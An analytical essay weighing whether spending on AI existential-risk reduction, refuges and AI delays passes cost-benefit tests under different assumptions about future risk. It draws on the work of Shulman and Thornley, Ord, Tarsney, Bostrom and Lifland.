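Decision theorists call a rule fanatical if it always prefers a tiny probability of a large enough gain to a certain, ordinary benefit. Maximising expected value is fanatical in this sense. Rethink Priorities says that anyone who bases the case for safety work only on AI ending the time of perils must be comfortable letting probabilities below 1% drive their decisions.

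How small the probabilities are depends on who is acting. If a government cuts transition risk by one percentage point and *p* is 1%, its measure has one chance in 10,000 of leading to a long, safe future, and about 95% of the measure's longtermist value depends on that chance. People already pay to reduce risks of this size to their own lives. By contrast, the million-dollar donation in Tarsney's example has about one chance in 50 trillion of making the difference to humanity's survival. Tarsney thinks the joint probability could be 10<sup>−18</sup> or less once it includes further unlikely assumptions, such as large-scale space settlement. Someone more hopeful about safety spending might estimate 10<sup>−8</sup>.

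Intuitions about such small probabilities are unreliable. Beckstead reports that people will pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million when they consider each separately. People may therefore feel that small chances shouldn't count because they can't tell them apart. Longtermists have the same problem when they choose *p*. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% cuts the saved future from 105*v* to 6*v*, though the change may feel minor.

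People who still reject fanaticism can change the decision rule in three main ways. The numbers below are for the case where *p* is 1% and expected value gives a gap of 262.

The simplest approach is to ignore small probabilities. A government that disregards anything less likely than one in 1,000 will disregard the long, safe future its measure might bring about, and the gap returns to about 12.5. But if a hundred governments each cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, each would treat its own measure as worthless, even for people alive today, although together the measures would avert eighty million early deaths in expectation. Tarsney describes a tidier version that removes the best and worst outcomes of each option up to some probability. If that probability were 1%, a policy that raised humanity's chance of lasting safety from 0.1% to 0.9% would count for almost nothing.

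Risk aversion gives more weight to bad outcomes and less to unlikely good ones. One way to model it is to square the chance of doing at least a given amount of good, so that a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 1% chance as 0.01%. The gap is then about 8, or about 7 if lasting safety were impossible. But this rule is extremely cautious in ordinary cases, since someone who follows it would rather save 26 people for certain than take an even chance of saving 100. A milder version, which treats that even chance as equal to saving 47 people for certain, still leaves a gap of about 155. Thorstad himself wonders whether risk aversion can be strong enough to outweigh fifteen orders of magnitude.

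The last way is to limit how much value a future can have. The gap is about 15 if no future can be worth more than 100*v*, and about 36 if the limit is 1,000*v*. There is no obvious way to choose the limit. Anyone who accepts the 100*v* limit must also prefer a guaranteed hundred centuries to a 99.9% chance of a million centuries.

Under Tarsney's more permissive approach, people may ignore small probabilities unless one option is at least as likely as the other to reach every possible level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Nobody knows how much value exists elsewhere in the universe, so the totals are already very uncertain. Given that uncertainty, even a small chance of a huge gain can improve the odds of reaching every level. He thinks the uncertainty is probably great enough that his donor should still choose the survival project whenever it has the higher expected value.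 But he calls the case borderline, because other reasonable probability estimates would leave the donor free to choose the health programme.

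## Use the result to decide on spending or delay

A safety measure's break-even point is the smallest cut in risk that would justify its cost. People who know the measure well can judge whether a cut of that size is plausible, even if they disagree about what the future is worth.

With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to Americans alive today, so a full point is worth about $5.2 trillion. Their $400 billion package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.08 points. For a longtermist, each point is worth more by a factor equal to the gap, so the break-even reduction is smaller by the same factor.

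| Whose lives count | Gap | Smallest cut that justifies $400 billion | The same cut as a chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | – | 0.08 points | 1 in 1,300 |
| Everyone, if risk stays at 20% a century | 12.5 | 0.006 points | 1 in 16,000 |
| Everyone, with the mixed beliefs from the averaging example | 410 | 0.0002 points | 1 in 530,000 |
| Everyone, if risk falls to 0.1% after the AI transition | 2,500 | 0.00003 points | 1 in 3.2 million |

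The last three rows are new calculations and show only the rough scale, because they apply a worldwide ratio of life-years to a dollar figure for Americans. The gap is also calculated for extinction, while the package targets any event that kills at least five billion people. If only a tenth of the catastrophes it prevented would have ended humanity, and the rest would have killed five of every nine people, the gap of 12.5 would shrink to about 3 and the gap of 2,500 to about 420.

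Nobody can tell whether a policy has one chance in three million of preventing a catastrophe or one in thirty million, or whether it makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. So someone who believes the gap is very wide has little reason to worry about a policy's price, but a lot of reason to worry that it might backfire.

### Measures that pass, and measures that depend on the future

The gap doesn't affect whether to fund measures that are worth their cost to people alive today. For example, the $10 billion for AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley's package needs only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe to be worth its cost to them. Anyone who thinks its chance is at least that high should fund it, whatever they think about extinction risk centuries from now.

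*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar result for much larger sums. It models a planner who cares about later generations but discounts the future at 3% a year. This planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove even a roughly 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. Discounting at 3% shrinks the distant future as much as a 95% extinction risk per century would, so distant generations contribute very little to this result. The result depends much more on the assumption that safe AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, which makes survival unusually valuable.

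Other measures are worth their cost only if future people count. The clearest case is refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Suppose a government spends $16.5 billion over ten years on refuges for 10,000 people. With a 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe that decade, the refuges save at most 185 lives in expectation, worth $1.3 billion at the lowest VSL. The benefit to people alive today is therefore far below the cost.

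Measures that save only a small group of survivors may be good value to a longtermist, but their value depends more on later risk than that of most measures, because rebuilding takes so long. If the population grew by 2% a year, 10,000 survivors would need about 680 years to become eight billion. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has about a 22% chance of lasting that long, and the rescued future is worth about 1.1*v* instead of 5*v*. At 0.1% per century, the slow start reduces the total by only about 1%.

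On Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that a pandemic destroys humanity's future in the next hundred years, and with the same rough conversion to dollars, the refuges break even at 20% if they rescue humanity from about one in 300 of those pandemics. If risk falls to 0.1%, one in 260,000 is enough. (They would do little against a hostile AI, which could presumably find them.)

### When a delay is worth its cost

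Delaying AI is a harder case, because it can harm the people it is meant to protect. In Bostrom's example, lives last 1,400 years and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the transition risk is 10%, a year's delay cuts it by one point, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the wait. For people alive today, that chance of dying is as bad as a 2.25-point rise in AI risk, which outweighs the one-point cut. If only their interests count, developers should go ahead.

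With lives that long, the gap is a factor of about 1.3 if risk stays at 20% a century and about 70 if it falls to 0.1%. A longtermist would accept the delay if it cut risk by at least 1.7 percentage points in the first case, or 0.03 points in the second. The delay actually cuts risk by one point, so a longtermist should refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second. In the second case, they would keep waiting for about twenty years, until AI risk had fallen to roughly 1%. After that, each year of delay would add more risk from other dangers than further research removed.

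Bostrom had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already long. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent from artificial general intelligence (AGI) could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. If a technique lowers a system's risk to a level such a developer will tolerate, the developer could launch it when they would otherwise have waited.

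Some measures aren't worth taking on any view. If a careful company stops work while its less careful rivals carry on, it gives up income, and the transition risk might not fall, or might even rise because the careful company has lost its lead. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If a pause makes catastrophe more likely, a wider gap makes the pause worse. A measure that does reduce the risk can still cost too much. Even with a gap of 2,500, a measure that costs $1 trillion would need about one chance in 1.3 million of preventing a catastrophe to be worth its cost, so one chance in ten million isn't enough.

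### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

Shulman and Thornley think that governments should fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that longtermists should not want them to fund more than that.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the best-known longtermist argument justifies too much spending. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice is worth making for a tiny reduction in risk. With a gap of 2,500, a reduction of one-thousandth of a percentage point would justify spending about $13 trillion, nearly half of America's annual output. They say such a policy might include paying researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, or building sealed colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, the government would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical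 care and parks. They think no democratic government could keep this up. High background risk makes the excess much smaller, since with a gap of 12.5 the same reduction in risk would justify only about $65 billion.

They also argue that governments would gain little extra safety by going further, because the measures longtermists like best, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, already pass the ordinary test. Nuclear war is an exception. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% but the existential risk from it at only 0.1%, so preventing one matters more to people alive today than to the distant future. Each measure also reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, a decade's pandemic risk is 1%, which is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads multiplied by a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future. Halving either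 chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

How much safety the cost-benefit policy would miss depends on how quickly returns to spending fall. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while the package would cost about $40 billion a year, or nearly four doublings. Suppose the cost-benefit policy would stop there, and each doubling removes the same amount of risk. With a gap of 12.5, the longtermist policy would continue for almost four more doublings, to $500 billion a year, so the cost-benefit policy would achieve only about half as much safety. With a gap of 2,500, it would achieve about a quarter as much, but the longtermist budget would be $100 trillion a year, roughly the world's entire output. If each doubling instead removes half as much risk as the one before, the first four would achieve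 over 90% of the risk reduction possible through spending. Shulman and Thornley's claim would then hold on any path of risk. Their example suggests returns might fall this fast, but nobody has measured it.

For refuges, which fail the ordinary cost-benefit test, Shulman and Thornley propose asking citizens what they would pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Public support may depend on how people are asked. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, 23% of participants judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted participants to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when participants were told to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to make their case to the public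 in this way, and to promise not to push governments beyond what citizens will pay for. They think voters may otherwise come to fear longtermists and shut them out.

### Ord's objections

Ord liked the idea of a cost-benefit case but doubted it would raise enough money. The United Kingdom has a fifth as many people as the United States and uses a VSL about a fifth as high, so the same cut in risk is worth about a twenty-fifth as much to the British. Thornley replied that the calculation used deliberately cautious inputs and that countries could share the cost. Britain would have to share it, because even Shulman and Thornley's less cautious benefit of $8 trillion comes to about $320 billion when divided by 25, less than the package's cost.

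Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every country would gain. Thornley's counterexample was the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain by acting alone, and more if others joined.

Ord also pointed out that a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if its last few billion dollars would fail. If the average dollar only just pays for itself, the government should stop well short of $400 billion. Thornley thought each measure would plausibly pass with more reasonable inputs, and he wrote a new paragraph using some of them. Ord's objection still applies to any measure that passes only because the paper averages it with better ones.

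Ord and Thornley disagreed most about overshooting. Ord thought the charge that longtermists overshoot was a straw man, since they can accept limits on what governments may demand of people and can respect political reality. His own long-term target for spending on existential risk is about 1% of world output. Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but said a government can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending.

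The gap does supply such a figure, but only after someone has chosen a path for future risk, and the figures for the two main paths differ by a factor of 200. A finance ministry would have to form a view on extinction risk over the next thousand years before it could approve a budget. The ordinary test avoids this problem, and I think this is the best practical argument for using it in government. The argument is weaker for a private donor, who doesn't need voters' consent.

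### How AI safety compares with other causes

Donors can also fund causes such as malaria prevention, so an AI safety measure can be worth its cost and still not be the best use of their money. Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested whether reducing existential risk would still rank first if only people alive today counted. He compared the cost of saving one life in several ways.

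| Cause | Cost per life saved | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 | $3 billion over 30 years removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 per human-life equivalent | Ten times as cost-effective as global health |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 | About a hundred times cheaper than a published estimate |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk |
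| Global health, such as malaria nets | $4,500 | Estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell |

Lifland treated figures within a factor of ten to a hundred of each other as roughly equal because the estimates are so uncertain. For example, the published estimate for pandemic work implies about $104,000 per life saved, which would make it far more expensive than malaria nets. He concluded that putting existential risk well ahead of other causes may require caring about future people.

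Commenters on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* mostly made the present-person case look weaker. One noted that Lifland's figures ignore how many people alive today will die of other causes first. Another thought the first billion dollars would be very cost-effective, but that donors will probably spend at least tens of billions over the coming decades, by which time an extra dollar might achieve 10 to 100 times less. This commenter thought reducing the risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives twenty times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The next percentage point might cost over $100 billion, making it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities.

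If returns did fall a hundredfold, AI safety would cost $37,500 per present life, about eight times as much as global health. Dividing by a gap of 12.5 brings the cost down to $3,000, which is only slightly better than malaria nets. Dividing by 2,500 brings it down to $15. High background risk therefore makes the choice between AI safety and global health a close one for a longtermist, while lasting safety makes it very lopsided. (The comparison leaves out any benefit that saving a child today brings to later generations.)

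Thorstad's practical conclusions in *High risk, low reward* fit the first of these cases. He accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable at today's low level of spending, but thinks that people who want to do the most good may do better to spend on those alive now. He considers this good news for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Critics say consequentialism asks too much of people, and it would ask even more if they had to neglect present poverty and injustice for the distant future. High background risk also gives people a reason to discount later benefits without claiming that later lives matter less.

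### Checking someone else's estimate

Suppose a charity claims that its programme cuts AI risk by 1% and is therefore worth a trillion lives, because 10<sup>14</sup> people could live in the next million years. Four questions are enough to test the claim.

| Question | Answer in this case | Lives the programme is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cut relative or absolute? | Relative: 1% of a 10% risk is 0.1 points | 100 billion |
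| Which path does risk follow? | The claim assumes a million years without extinction. At 20% a century, humanity can expect five centuries | 55 million |
| | If risk falls to 0.1% a century, it can expect a thousand centuries | 11 billion |
| What is each century worth? | The claim assumes about ten billion lives a century. If only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, the total is far smaller | about 30 million |
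| How likely is each path? | With a 10% credence in the fall to 0.1% and 90% in a constant 20%, at a steady population | about 1.1 billion |

The last figure is about a thousand times smaller than the charity's, but still about 140 times the eight million early deaths the programme would avert among people alive today. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 10% credence in lasting safety, so that is the number to ask the charity to defend. If the credence were 1%, the programme would be worth about 160 million lives.
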